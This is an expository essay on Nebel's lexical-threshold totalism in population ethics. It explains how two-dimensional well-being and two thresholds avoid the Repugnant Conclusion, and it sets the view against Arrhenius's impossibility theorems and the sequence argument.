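# Nebel's "Totalism without Repugnance": Adding Up Well-Being While Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion

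## The Repugnant Conclusion and the main answers to it

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, would exist. Its simplest rule is to add up everyone's well-being and prefer the larger sum. This seems to have the unwelcome consequence that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than billions of people with wonderful lives. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel (2022) argues that this doesn't follow if well-being has more structure than a single number can capture. In that case, more well-being can always be better without any number of barely worthwhile lives outweighing enough excellent ones.

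The chapter appeared in *Ethics and Existence: The Legacy of Derek Parfit*, an Oxford University Press collection in memory of Parfit, who did most to establish population ethics. It grew out of a 2015 thesis for Oxford's BPhil, a graduate degree in philosophy. Parfit supervised the thesis, and he had posed the problem the chapter answers three decades earlier.

### From adding up to repugnance

Totalism ranks distributions of well-being by their sums, so one is better than another if and only if its sum is greater. Standard totalism adds an assumption about measurement: a single real number gives the well-being of each life, with zero for a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Let an excellent life score 100 and a life barely worth living score 1. (Nebel shortens "barely worth living" to "mediocre", and the word has only that sense from now on.)

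Ten billion excellent lives at 100 points each sum to one trillion points, so more than a trillion mediocre lives at one point each would be better. If a mediocre life scores only a thousandth of a point, it takes more than a quadrillion of them. Some number is always large enough because the real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that for any two positive amounts, enough copies of the smaller exceed the larger. This leads to the Repugnant Conclusion that for any number of excellent lives, some number of lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit (1984) named the conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* and compared the vast population to a heap of milk bottles with one drop in each, which might hold more milk than a smaller collection of full ones.

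Parfit thought it irrelevant whether any planet could support such a crowd. We can still imagine the crowd by imagining one life that is barely worth living and then many more like it. By contrast, we cannot imagine Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being who gets so much out of resources that everyone else should starve to feed it, because its life would have to be millions of times better than the best life anyone knows. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) point out in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that the problem arises not only for totalism but for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal.

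### Accepting it

Some philosophers think the conclusion is true. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) gives the best argument for it, adapted from one of Parfit's. In world A, a million people are at 100. In world A+, the same people are at 101, and there are 99 million extra people at 1. Everyone in A is better off in A+, and the extra people have lives worth living, so A+ looks better than A. In world Z, all 100 million people are at 3. Compared with A+, the total rises from 200 million to 300 million, the average rises from 2 to 3, and the inequality disappears, so Z looks better than A+. The argument also assumes transitivity, which means that if one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. It follows that Z, where everyone is at 3, is better than A, where everyone is at 100.

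Anyone who rejects the result has to say which step fails. Huemer adds reasons to distrust the feeling that some step must fail. People comparing the worlds tend to ask which they would rather live in, which ignores how many people each world contains. They can't feel the difference between a million and a billion. They are also bad at compounding small quantities. For example, a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, replies that nobody needs to picture the crowd to understand the belief that no crowd would be large enough. That is true, but Huemer's complaint is that the belief is unreliable, and it could be unreliable even if everyone understood it.

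Another answer, from Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg, is that a life barely worth living may be much better than it sounds, and that privileged people in rich countries may typically have such lives themselves. If so, the vast population would live about as well as these privileged people do, and the conclusion would hardly be repugnant.

Nebel's first argument against the rivals is aimed at this move. Totalism has a mirror-image consequence, the Negative Repugnant Conclusion: for any number of horrible lives, some number of lives very nearly worth living would be worse. Put a horrible life at −100 and a life nearly worth living at −1, and ten billion horrible lives are less bad than anything over a trillion of the others. Now raise the standard for a life worth living until most affluent Westerners only just meet it. People who fall just short of the standard are then only slightly worse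 off than affluent Westerners, and a large enough number of them would be worse than billions of people tortured for their entire lives. The higher the bar, the easier the first conclusion is to accept and the harder the second. (Tim Mulgan had noticed this in 2002.)

The argument is too strong for Tännsjö and Ryberg to dismiss, but it is much weaker against Huemer, whose position never depended on the high bar.

 

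Huemer holds that intuitions about adding up small values go wrong wherever they occur, including the intuition that no number of headaches could be as bad as one death. Someone who agrees with him can accept the negative version of the Repugnant Conclusion as well as the positive one.

Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 other philosophers, economists and demographers take a more cautious position in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021). They neither endorse nor reject the conclusion, and argue only that a theory can be minimally adequate without avoiding it. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion, and others doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for the test to work. They propose no theory of their own and leave open whether avoiding the conclusion is still desirable. If it is, a version of totalism that avoids it without serious drawbacks is still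 worth looking for.

### Changing the rule

Most critics of totalism reject the Repugnant Conclusion and change the rule for adding up well-being. One way is to let extra lives count for less as the population grows, so that the combined value of mediocre lives approaches a ceiling and never reaches the value of ten billion excellent ones. Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng both described theories of this kind, though Ng did not endorse the one he described. Their versions behave like totalism in small populations and like a ranking by average well-being in large ones. If ten billion people are at 100, adding a billion mediocre lives lowers the average to 91, while adding ten million horrible lives at −100 lowers it only to 99.8. A ranking by averages therefore favours adding the horrible lives. This is a case of the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than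 a larger number of people with good ones. Parfit also objects that the badness of suffering doesn't shrink as more people suffer, and that it is hard to see why good lives should follow a different rule.

Nebel's second argument against the rival views applies to all of them. It rests on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected people to two populations never changes how the two compare. If lives have diminishing value, separability fails, because what a new life adds depends on how many other people exist and how well off they are, including strangers on distant planets whom we cannot affect. Huemer similarly objects that the happiness of the ancient Egyptians would bear on whether to have children today.

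Nebel also doubts that value diminishes within a single life. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined an oyster-like creature with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. If it never gets bored and remembers nothing, the second half of its life could repeat the first exactly, and there is no obvious reason why the second half should be worth less. A critic of the distant-planets argument could reject its premise that the value of outcomes sometimes bears on what people ought to do. Without that premise, distant strangers might affect which outcome is better but not what anyone ought to do.

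Critical-level views keep separability. They subtract some positive level, say 10, from every life's score, so adding a life is an improvement only if it scores above that level. A mediocre life with a score of 1 then contributes −9, and no number of such lives can be better than the excellent population. But a horrible life with a score of −100 contributes −110, so ten billion horrible lives are less bad than 123 billion mediocre ones, even though the mediocre lives are all worth living. These views also imply a weaker Repugnant Conclusion, in which enough lives just above the critical level are better than the excellent population. Parfit grants that this would be much easier to accept if those lives were reasonably good.

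Other philosophers replace the level with a range. Adding a life within the range produces an outcome that is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the original. The two outcomes are incommensurable. Allowing this means giving up completeness, the principle that of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other. Nebel illustrates incommensurability with two Beatles albums, *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul*. Neither seems better, but they can't be equally good either, because one more great song on *Revolver* would improve it without making it better than *Rubber Soul*.

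Thornley explains in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that critical-range views avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion but imply widespread incommensurability. However good one population is and however bad another, some third population is neither worse than the good one nor better than the bad one.

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin give up transitivity instead. Imagine fifty years of ecstasy being replaced by a slightly milder but far longer-lasting pleasure, then that pleasure by another, and so on. Each change looks like an improvement, yet the age of faint pleasure at the end looks worse than the ecstasy at the beginning. Rachels and Temkin can accept all of these judgements, but the resulting ranking is cyclic. Huemer recalls the standard warning that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end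 up with the original item and less money. Rachels questions whether it is always rational to choose the better option. If it isn't, a cyclic ranking need not lead to these losses. The more basic difficulty for a totalist is that a ranking by total well-being can't be cyclic, and Nebel treats transitivity as beyond dispute.

Parfit's own proposal, in the 1986 essay "Overpopulation and the Quality of Life", was perfectionism, the view that a change that costs the world one of the best things in life is a change for the worse, even if it brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. On this view, a world that has lost Mozart and kept only muzak is worse, however many people enjoy the muzak. Perfectionism identifies what seems wrong with a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living. But Huemer objects that it also implies that letting a few people hear Mozart might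 matter more than food and medicine for millions. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *New book to further the legacy of Derek Parfit*, Gustaf Arrhenius suggests that the huge population might not lack the best things, because lives barely worth living could contain some of them, thinly spread or offset by agony.

Perfectionism is not a form of totalism, because Parfit allowed that the worse world might contain much more well-being. A totalist who wants to give priority to the best things has to build that priority into the measure of well-being.

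### Lexical views and Arrhenius's theorems

On a lexical view, enough of a higher good is better than, or at least not worse than, any amount of a lower good. John Stuart Mill's ranking of intellectual pleasures above bodily ones is often read this way. In the 1980s James Griffin suggested that fifty years with love, understanding and accomplishment outrank any number of years with just enough simple pleasure to go on. Griffin also saw that this matters for population ethics, because arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion rest on the assumption that well-being lies on one additive scale, where enough small amounts eventually exceed a large one.

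In 2000, Philip Kitcher described a way of adding up well-being that can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. It assigns each life two numbers, one for the important goods and one for the trivial goods, and adds each separately across people. The population with the higher important total ranks higher, and the trivial totals only break ties. If a mediocre life scores zero on the important dimension, so do a trillion mediocre lives, and the excellent population ranks higher. The scheme gives up the Archimedean property but keeps separability, transitivity and completeness. Kitcher did not endorse it and warned that it might be only a formal solution.

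It proved useful against a set of results that had made the whole search look hopeless. Arrhenius proved six theorems about rankings of populations, each showing that a handful of very plausible conditions cannot all hold together. They concern populations that would exist for certain; risk brings further difficulties. The first theorem has three conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, the first is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better.
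- Quality: some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives with very low positive welfare.
- Quantity: a slight drop in everyone's welfare, if their lives remain good, can always be made up for by a large enough increase in numbers.

The proof starts with the excellent population that Quality describes. Lowering everyone's welfare slightly and adding enough people to compensate gives a population that is at least as good. Repeating this step eventually gives a crowd whose lives are barely worth living, and by transitivity this crowd is at least as good as the excellent population. If everyone in the crowd is then made very slightly better off, Egalitarian Dominance implies that the new crowd is better than the old one. The new crowd is therefore also better than the excellent population, which contradicts Quality.

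The sixth theorem, which Arrhenius considers the strongest, keeps Egalitarian Dominance and weakens the other conditions. One of its conditions, Non-Elitism, requires that a slight loss to one better-off person can be outweighed by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level. Another rules out only a more extreme version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which any population of excellent lives is worse than some population that combines a group of horrible lives with enough lives barely worth living.

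Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, pointed out that the stepwise argument for the Repugnant Conclusion works only if a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. A lexical view can deny this. Consider a life that contains only one second of mild pleasure, then a life with two seconds, and so on. Each added second improves the life, but no number of them makes it as good as a life with friendship, knowledge and purpose. Reaching that level requires adding a new kind of good at some point, and that is not a slight change.

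Without that assumption, the two-number version of totalism meets all three conditions of the first theorem. Quantity holds because a slight drop in welfare affects only the trivial dimension, and extra people can always make up for it. Quality holds because mediocre lives contain no important goods, however many such lives there are. Carlson shows that the view also satisfies the conditions of the fourth, fifth and sixth theorems. Thomas (2018), in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, likewise argues that some of the theorems depend on an assumption about the structure of welfare that should not be taken for granted.

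The second and third theorems are harder to escape, because they include a condition called Inequality Aversion that the two-number view violates. Roughly, the condition is that for any group of very well-off people, there is some larger, worse-off group such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at one level in between. If that level exceeds the lowest by only a second of mild pleasure, the condition implies that giving enough people one extra second each is worth at least as much as raising many people from mediocre lives to excellent ones. Carlson finds this contestable, and notes that standard totalism satisfies the condition even though it gives no weight to equality. The condition therefore doesn't express an aversion to inequality.

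This shows that the conditions are consistent if well-being has a lexical structure, but it may not have one. Arrhenius finds it plausible that small steps connect good lives with poor ones. The simple ordering also has an extreme consequence. Any important total, however small, beats any trivial total, so one excellent life outranks a trillion mediocre lives. Carlson concedes that such trumping is perhaps not very plausible. Nebel rejects it and introduces thresholds to avoid it.

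## Nebel's rule: two dimensions of well-being and two thresholds

### From one number to a pair

Nebel's thresholds apply to a measure of well-being with two components. The argument for having two starts from a comparison between single lives, which McTaggart made in 1927 when he introduced the oyster-like creature. The creature is incapable of virtue or love and has only its slight surplus of pleasure over pain. The other life lasts a million years, with knowledge, virtue, love, pleasure and intense consciousness throughout. McTaggart concluded that the oyster-like life would be the better of the two if it went on for long enough. He expected many people to find this repugnant.

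The reasoning is the same as for the Repugnant Conclusion, with years in place of people. If each oyster-like year adds the same small amount, enough of them outweigh the million-year life. The cases differ in that a longer life is better for the person living it, whereas some philosophers think that a larger population is better for no one. Nebel still prefers a solution that covers both, and uses a third case to identify the problem. For any number of very long oyster-like lives, some number of very short oyster-like lives would be better. Hardly anyone objects to this "mundane conclusion", even though many small amounts outweigh fewer large ones here too. So the problem must lie in what excellent lives contain and oyster-like lives lack, not in adding up small amounts as such.

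Nebel therefore follows the economist Amartya Sen in treating well-being as a vector, a list of numbers, and borrows Kitcher's two dimensions. Each life is a pair (i, t), with i for the important goods and t for the trivial ones. Virtue, knowledge and friendship might be important and mild sensory pleasures trivial, though the model leaves this open. The four kinds of life then look like this:

- A mediocre life has i = 0 and t above 0.
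- A life nearly worth living has i = 0 and t below 0.
- An excellent life has i above 0.
- A horrible life has i below 0.

A neutral life is (0, 0), and lives at (1, 5) and (2, −3) sum to (3, 2).

We also need a rule for deciding which of two sums is greater. Kitcher's rule, which Nebel calls the standard lexical ordering, ranks pairs by i and uses t only to break ties. This blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. It also implies that a trillion lives nearly worth living, whose total i is 0, can't be worse than a population of horrible lives, whose i is negative. McTaggart's conclusion fails too, since no amount of mild pleasure raises i. Some older views have a similar structure. W. D. Ross placed virtue higher on the scale of value than pleasure ever reaches, and Edmund Gurney suggested that some duration of torture would be worse than any duration of moderate pain.

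But the standard lexical ordering is too extreme. Besides ranking one excellent life above any number of mediocre ones, it ranks one horrible life below any number of lives nearly worth living. Within a single life, it counts the smallest gain in the more important dimension as an improvement, however much pleasure is lost. Even John Rawls, who gave the basic liberties lexical priority in his theory of justice, thought that a lexical order could not in general be strictly correct.

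### Why "enough" turns into "any"

Griffin distinguished "trumping", where any amount of one good outranks any amount of another, from "discontinuity", where a large enough amount of one good outranks any amount of another. He found discontinuity more plausible. *Millian Superiorities* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2005) formally defined the two relations. In the now usual terms, excellent lives are strongly superior to mediocre lives if any number of excellent lives is better than any number of mediocre ones, and weakly superior if some number of excellent lives is better than any number of mediocre ones.

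Griffin hoped for weak superiority without strong superiority. On such a view, ten billion excellent lives could be better than any number of mediocre lives, even though one excellent life is not better than a million mediocre lives. Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, proved that additive value rules this out, and the result also appears in Jensen (2008), *Millian Superiorities and the Repugnant Conclusion*. The proof requires separability, transitivity and completeness.

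1. By completeness, a million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life.
2. Add a million mediocre lives to both sides. By separability, two million mediocre lives are at least as good as a million mediocre lives plus one excellent life.
3. Return to step 1 and add one excellent life to both sides. A million mediocre lives plus one excellent life are at least as good as two excellent lives.
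4. By transitivity, two million mediocre lives are at least as good as two excellent lives.

Repeating these steps shows that three million mediocre lives are at least as good as three excellent ones, and eventually that ten quadrillion mediocre lives are at least as good as ten billion excellent ones. This contradicts our starting assumption. Other numbers would give the same result.

Weakening separability to cover only adding the same lives to both sides, and not removing them, would not block the proof. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, shows that the proof requires only this half of the principle. Giving up separability altogether would block the proof, but Jensen shows that the value of ever more mediocre lives then has an upper bound, which brings back the views on which extra lives have diminishing value.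 Nebel also considers separability a core feature of totalism, since it is hard to see how a population's value could be a sum without it. With transitivity taken as given, the remaining assumption to question is completeness, which the proof uses in step 1.

Without completeness, if one population is not better than another, it no longer follows that the other is at least as good, so we need two more relations. Excellent lives are strongly noninferior to mediocre lives if no number of excellent lives is worse than any number of mediocre ones. They are weakly noninferior if some number of excellent lives is not worse than any number of mediocre ones. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires weak noninferiority, because the conclusion is that every number of excellent lives is worse than some number of mediocre lives.

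Weak noninferiority also implies its strong form, and this argument doesn't need completeness. Thornley supposes, for the sake of argument, that a million mediocre lives are better than one excellent life. Adding a million mediocre lives to both sides makes two million mediocre lives better than a million mediocre lives plus one excellent life. Adding one excellent life to both sides of the original comparison makes that mixed population better than two excellent lives. So two million mediocre lives are better than two excellent lives, three million are better than three, and so on, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who wants to avoid it while keeping separability and transitivity has to hold that no number of mediocre lives is better than even one excellent life.

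That is a strong commitment, but it is weaker than strong superiority. The two would be equivalent if completeness held. One excellent life would then be at least as good as any number of mediocre lives, and it could not be equally good as some number of them, because adding one more would make them better than it. So it would have to be better than any number. If completeness fails, one excellent life and a vast mediocre population can be incommensurable. Nebel takes this option, though he later came to doubt that anything is incommensurable.

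The difference affects which acts are permissible. Suppose an act is wrong exactly when its outcome is worse than that of some alternative, and we can either spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or cure the minor headaches of a great many people. If any amount of agony were worse than any amount of mild discomfort, curing the headaches would be wrong however many people had them. With noninferiority alone, either choice is permissible once the number of headaches is large enough. Nebel finds this reasonable for a few hours of torture, but thinks it would be wrong to cure the headaches if we could instead spare the prisoner a whole year of torture.

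In a second example, a friend has a few days to live unless you connect her to Nozick's experience machine, which would give her many years of mild sensory pleasure. Nebel thinks connecting her may be permissible if there are enough years, but never obligatory. If she had several decades of good life ahead of her outside the machine, he thinks connecting her would be wrong no matter how many years the machine gave her.

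### Building the rule

A rule for comparing sums has to produce these relations. Let (iX, tX) be the sum of well-being in population X. The first attempt uses a single threshold, Δ, which is a fixed amount of important good. X is at least as great as Y if iX exceeds iY by more than Δ, or if X is at least as high as Y on both dimensions. Setting Δ to zero gives the standard lexical ordering again. With a positive Δ, one excellent life need not be better than a huge mediocre population, because its lead on the important dimension may be too small.

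The threshold applies to the difference in important goods between the two populations, not to the total in either. If X instead had to contain more than Δ important goods overall, adding the same excellent people to both populations could raise X above the threshold and change the comparison, which would violate separability.

With Δ alone, however, an important gain of Δ or less can't make up for even the smallest trivial loss. For example, one excellent life is ahead of one short oyster-like life on the important dimension, but not by more than Δ, and is slightly behind on the trivial dimension. The excellent life would therefore not be better, which seems plainly wrong.

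Nebel repairs this with a second threshold, δ, on the trivial dimension. The full rule is the lexical-threshold view. X is at least as great as Y if and only if either

1. iX − iY > Δ, or
2. iX ≥ iY, and either
   - (a) tX ≥ tY, or
   - (b) (iX − iY)/(tY − tX) > Δ/δ.

Clause (1) covers important gains so large that no trivial loss can outweigh them. Clause (2a) covers populations that are at least as high as the alternative on both dimensions. Clause (2b) lets a smaller important gain outweigh a trivial loss if the loss is small enough relative to the gain, with the ratio of the thresholds as the exchange rate. The important and trivial dimensions don't need a common unit. If we count pleasure in hours instead of days, both the trivial loss and δ become 24 times larger, so the comparison comes out the same. Each dimension does need a ratio scale, which has a natural zero, as length and mass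 do.

The rule doesn't quite match Nebel's explanation of δ as the greatest trivial quantity that an important quantity of exactly Δ would outweigh. By that explanation, (Δ, 0) should be greater than (0, δ). But the important gain is exactly Δ, so clause (1) fails, and the ratio is exactly Δ/δ, so clause (2b) fails too. The rule therefore makes the two quantities incommensurable. Nebel's preprint has the same strict inequality, so this is not a printer's error. Changing "greater than" to "at least" in (2b) would remove the mismatch and affect little else. The numbers below follow the published rule.

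### The rule in numbers

Nebel sets no values for the thresholds. For illustration, let Δ be 10 and δ be 1,000, and let an excellent life be (1, 0) and a mediocre life (0, 1). Each unit of important gain can then outweigh any trivial loss below 100. Once the gain passes 10, it outweighs a trivial loss of any size.

| Excellent lives | Better than | Incommensurable with | Worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
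| 1 | up to 99 mediocre lives | 100 or more | no number |
| 5 | up to 499 | 500 or more | no number |
| 10 | up to 999 | 1,000 or more | no number |
| 11 | any number | none | no number |

Excellent lives are weakly superior to mediocre lives because eleven excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones. They are not strongly superior, because one excellent life is not better than 100 mediocre lives. The last column shows strong noninferiority, which holds because a population that is behind on the important dimension can never be at least as great as the other population. Ten billion excellent lives are far past the threshold, so the Repugnant Conclusion is false under this rule. The same pattern holds in reverse for negative lives. If a horrible life is at (−1, 0) and a life nearly worth living is at (0, −1), eleven horrible lives are worse than any number of lives nearly worth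 living. One horrible life is worse than up to 99 lives nearly worth living and incommensurable with 100 or more.

Ten excellent lives are not better than a thousand mediocre ones, but eleven are better than a trillion. Any rule that has weak superiority without strong superiority has a smallest sufficient number of excellent lives, so it must have an abrupt jump like this somewhere, though not necessarily between ten and eleven.

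It is harder to set Δ where Nebel's own examples require. If several decades of good life are better than any length of time in the experience machine, those decades must be worth more than Δ. But then a single excellent life of that length is also worth more than Δ, and it is better than any number of mediocre lives, which is the extreme result the rule was meant to avoid. The year of torture raises the same problem for horrible lives. Nebel assumes that Δ doesn't vary with the population, which rules out a lower threshold for single lives. We therefore have to give up either the judgements about the decades and the year of torture, or the idea that one excellent life is incommensurable with a vast mediocre population. The numbers in the table conflict with the judgements, since they make a whole excellent life worth only a tenth of Δ. Nebel allows that readers may not share these judgements,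 and the rule doesn't depend on them.

### Why the rule is consistent

The rule satisfies separability because it depends only on the differences iX − iY and tX − tY, and adding the same people to both populations changes neither difference.

A pair of differences is "permitted" if it makes X at least as great as Y. The difference between X and Z is the difference between X and Y plus the difference between Y and Z, so transitivity holds because two permitted pairs always add up to a permitted pair. No permitted pair contains an important loss, so if either contains an important gain above 10, their sum does too, and clause (1) applies. Otherwise, any trivial loss in either pair is less than 100 times the important gain in that pair. If the sum contains a trivial loss, that loss is therefore less than 100 times the combined important gain, and clause (2b) applies. If the sum contains no trivial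 loss, clause (2a) applies.

However, permitted differences can't always be scaled down. Eleven excellent lives are better than 11,000 mediocre lives, because the important gain of 11 exceeds Δ. But with both sides divided by eleven, one excellent life is not better than 1,000 mediocre lives, because one excellent life can outweigh at most 99. This couldn't happen in an ordering by a single number, because if eleven copies of one thing outweighed eleven copies of another, one copy of the first would also have to outweigh one copy of the second.

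This is also how the rule escapes Jensen's proof. The proof infers from "one excellent life is not better than 1,000 mediocre lives" that "1,000 mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life". Under Nebel's rule neither population is at least as good as the other, so the proof has no such ranking to extend to larger populations. Even if the two populations in each of eleven comparisons are incommensurable, one combined population can still be better than the other.

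### Is it still totalism?

Combining this rule with totalism gives lexical-threshold totalism. Someone might object that a view with two dimensions, priority for one of them and gaps in the ordering is no longer totalist. Nebel replies that vectors can be added just as single numbers can, and that Sen makes a good case for treating utility as a vector in moral theories based on utility. The economist John Chipman went further in 1960 and defined utility itself as a lexicographic ordering represented by a vector. As for the gaps, adding up the components doesn't depend on how we then order the results, and more well-being is still always better. Totalists may also have other reasons to reject completeness, such as comparisons between people that are too imprecise to rank every outcome.

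This is a convincing defence of the name "totalism", but it does less to support the view itself, because the sums alone don't settle which population is better. Two totalists could agree on every pair of totals and still disagree about whether ten excellent lives contain more well-being than a thousand mediocre ones, because they set Δ differently. On Nebel's view, the ordering determines what "more well-being" means, and the case for the ordering rests on judgements about which outcomes are better.

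Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, later asks whether well-being has a sum at all, which both kinds of totalism take for granted. Lengths add up because we can lay two rods end to end, and the length of the result behaves like a sum. But two objects at 2°C don't have a total temperature of 4°C. In measurement theory, a way of combining things has to satisfy five axioms before single numbers can represent it by addition. These include transitivity, completeness, an independence condition much like separability, and an Archimedean condition. Lexical-threshold totalism violates completeness and the Archimedean condition. Nebel notes that vectors may still allow a kind of addition when one of these two fails, and cites separate work by Carlson for each case, but lexical-threshold totalism needs both to fail together.

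It is harder to say what corresponds to laying rods end to end. One candidate is joining stretches of a life, so that the sum of two people's well-being is the value of one long life made of parts as good as theirs. This ignores the order of events, although many people think a life that improves is better than one that declines. It also creates a problem for anyone who resists McTaggart's conclusion. Suppose an excellent life divides into equally good hours. If no amount of mild pleasure is better than the whole life, then by the noninferiority argument no amount is better than any one of its hours, and a single hour would be no worse than a million oyster-like years. Imagining one person living everyone's lives in sequence avoids adding up value within a life, but it relies on a controversial view of personal identity. It also implies that anyone with a good life would be better off repeating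 it endlessly. A more technical proposal combines the basic facts that are good or bad for people, but it needs assumptions so demanding that Nebel thinks it unreasonable to be confident in them.

The simplest candidate for an account of sums is to combine populations and compare how good the combinations are. Egalitarians can't accept this, because the value of a combined population may depend on inequality between its parts. Totalists can accept it, but it defines each person's well-being as what their life contributes to the value of the population. This makes it difficult for totalists to say that one population is better than another *because* it contains more well-being. Nebel ends the paper undecided about whether the sum of well-being exists.

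## Small differences between lives

Even if well-being has a sum, lexical-threshold totalism also needs excellent lives to contain important goods and mediocre lives to contain none. This creates a dilemma about the lives in between. If important goods can come in tiny amounts, a version of the Repugnant Conclusion returns, but if they can't, two almost identical lives may differ enormously in value.

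### Tiny amounts of important goods

An excellent life is again (1, 0), but some lives might score only 0.001 on the important dimension. More than ten trillion of these lives would have a higher total on that dimension than ten billion excellent ones, so the larger population would be better, although each person in it would have almost none of what matters most. Jesper Ryberg pressed an objection of this kind in 1996. Nebel grants that a complete answer would require a theory of well-being, and doesn't offer one, but argues that several plausible theories can meet the objection.

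On some theories, the important goods are all-or-nothing. Autonomy and meaning come in degrees, but what matters most may be whether a person is autonomous enough or a life meaningful enough, in which case no life can have just a thousandth of the good in question.

On others, the important dimension is a combination of goods, such as Griffin's love, understanding and accomplishment. If a life scores above zero only when it has all of these, even a life with a low positive score is quite good overall. So it isn't repugnant that enough such lives are better than a smaller number of longer and richer ones.

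Sen's theory of well-being has both features. It judges a life mainly by the person's capabilities, or what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, being respected or taking part in public life. We might care about whether someone has a capability at all and ignore slight improvements in it. Capabilities and achievements also depend on each other, since some capabilities require already doing or being certain things, and some achievements require choice and ability. A life that is at all good in the important ways is therefore plausibly quite good overall.

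Hedonists, who think that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, can use the rule only if they give some pleasures or pains lexical priority over others. Nebel concedes that those who refuse to do this can't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while remaining totalists. He doesn't think this counts against the rule, because the right way to add up what makes life worth living should depend on what those things are. That is a fair answer, but it means the rule helps only totalists who already hold a suitable theory of well-being.

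### The sequence argument

The reply to Ryberg that appeals to all-or-nothing goods relies on a gap between lives that have them and lives that don't. But Parfit observed that fairly smooth continua connect Mozart with muzak, and the same seems true of lives. In a sequence from an excellent life to a mediocre one, each life could be almost the same as the one before, with perhaps one more second of pain or one second less of beautiful music. Carlson escaped Arrhenius's theorems by denying that steps of slightly lower *welfare* always connect two lives. Thornley describes the steps in non-evaluative terms, as seconds of pain or music, and it is much harder to deny that enough of those steps connect any two lives.

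Suppose a sequence of lives runs from excellent to mediocre in small steps. If any number of lives of each kind is worse than some number of the next kind, then by transitivity any number of excellent lives is worse than some number of mediocre ones, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. To avoid it, some kind of life in the sequence must be weakly noninferior to the next, meaning that some number of lives of that kind is not worse than any number of the next. Given separability, it must also be strongly noninferior, meaning that even one such life is not worse than any number of the next. If the two kinds differ only by a second of pain, one life of the better kind is still not worse than ten billion of the other.

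Ryberg and Arrhenius concluded, more strongly, that some life in the sequence would have to be weakly superior to the next. Nebel replies that this assumes completeness. If no number of lives of one kind is better than every number of the next kind, it doesn't follow that some number of the next kind is better, because the two populations could be incommensurable. Excellent lives could therefore be weakly superior to mediocre ones even though no life in the sequence is weakly superior to the next.

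However, this reply conflicts with Nebel's own rule if every life has a definite pair of scores. The important score is positive at the start of the sequence and zero at the end, so at some step it must fall from a positive number to zero or below. Say it falls from 0.01 to 0. The important total for any number of lives after the drop is then 0, while 1,001 lives just before it have a total of 10.01. With Δ at 10, as in the earlier example, the difference exceeds Δ, so the 1,001 lives are better than any number of the later ones by clause (1) of the rule. A smaller score before the drop would only require more lives. The life just before the drop is weakly superior to the one just after it. Thornley points out that lexical views require the higher goods to fall to zero somewhere in the sequence. Under Nebel's rule, this fall produces weak superiority and not just noninferiority.

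The reply can be saved if some lives lack definite scores. A simple example has three kinds of life, with scores set far apart to keep the arithmetic easy. An upper life has an important score of 1 and a trivial score of 3, written (1, 3). A lower life is (0, 1), and a middle life could equally well be (1, 2) or (0, 2). One population counts as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on both scorings of the middle lives.

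- If middle lives score 1, enough of them are better than any number of upper lives. If they score 0, no number of them is better than even one upper life. Upper lives are therefore strongly noninferior to middle lives, but not weakly superior.
- If middle lives score 0, enough lower lives are better than any number of middle ones. If they score 1, no number of lower lives is better than even one middle life. Middle lives are therefore strongly noninferior to lower lives, but again not weakly superior.
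- Eleven upper lives are still better than any number of lower lives.

This gives the result Nebel wanted, but now two steps show strong noninferiority instead of one. *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* (Baker 2024) reports a proof from *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument* (Rabinowicz 2022) that there must always be at least two. Suppose there were only one. Enough of the lives just before that step would be better than some excellent population that is better than any number of mediocre lives. And for any number of the lives just after the step, some number of mediocre lives would be better. By transitivity, the life before the step would be weakly superior to the life after it, which is what the reply was meant to avoid.

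Baker also cites Jensen's objection that this creates a zone of incommensurability in which the differences in value between lives seem to disappear. Some differences remain, since in the example an upper life is still better than a middle life, and a middle life is better than a lower one. The more serious problem for Nebel is that the incommensurability now comes from the lives themselves, and the thresholds Δ and δ can't provide it.

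### Is the puzzle only a matter of vagueness?

Nebel accepts that it may seem absurd for any life to be strongly noninferior to a near-copy of itself, and offers a further reply based on the sorites paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that a single grain is a heap, and philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

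We can put the sequence argument in the same form. Suppose that no life is strongly noninferior to its successor, and that a thousand lives of one kind in the sequence are better than any number of mediocre lives. Then some number of lives of the next kind must be better than those thousand, and therefore better than any number of mediocre lives. So if one life in the sequence is weakly superior to mediocre lives, the next is too, and so on down to the mediocre life itself. That is absurd, but the premise that a slight change never makes an excellent life stop being excellent leads to a similar absurdity.

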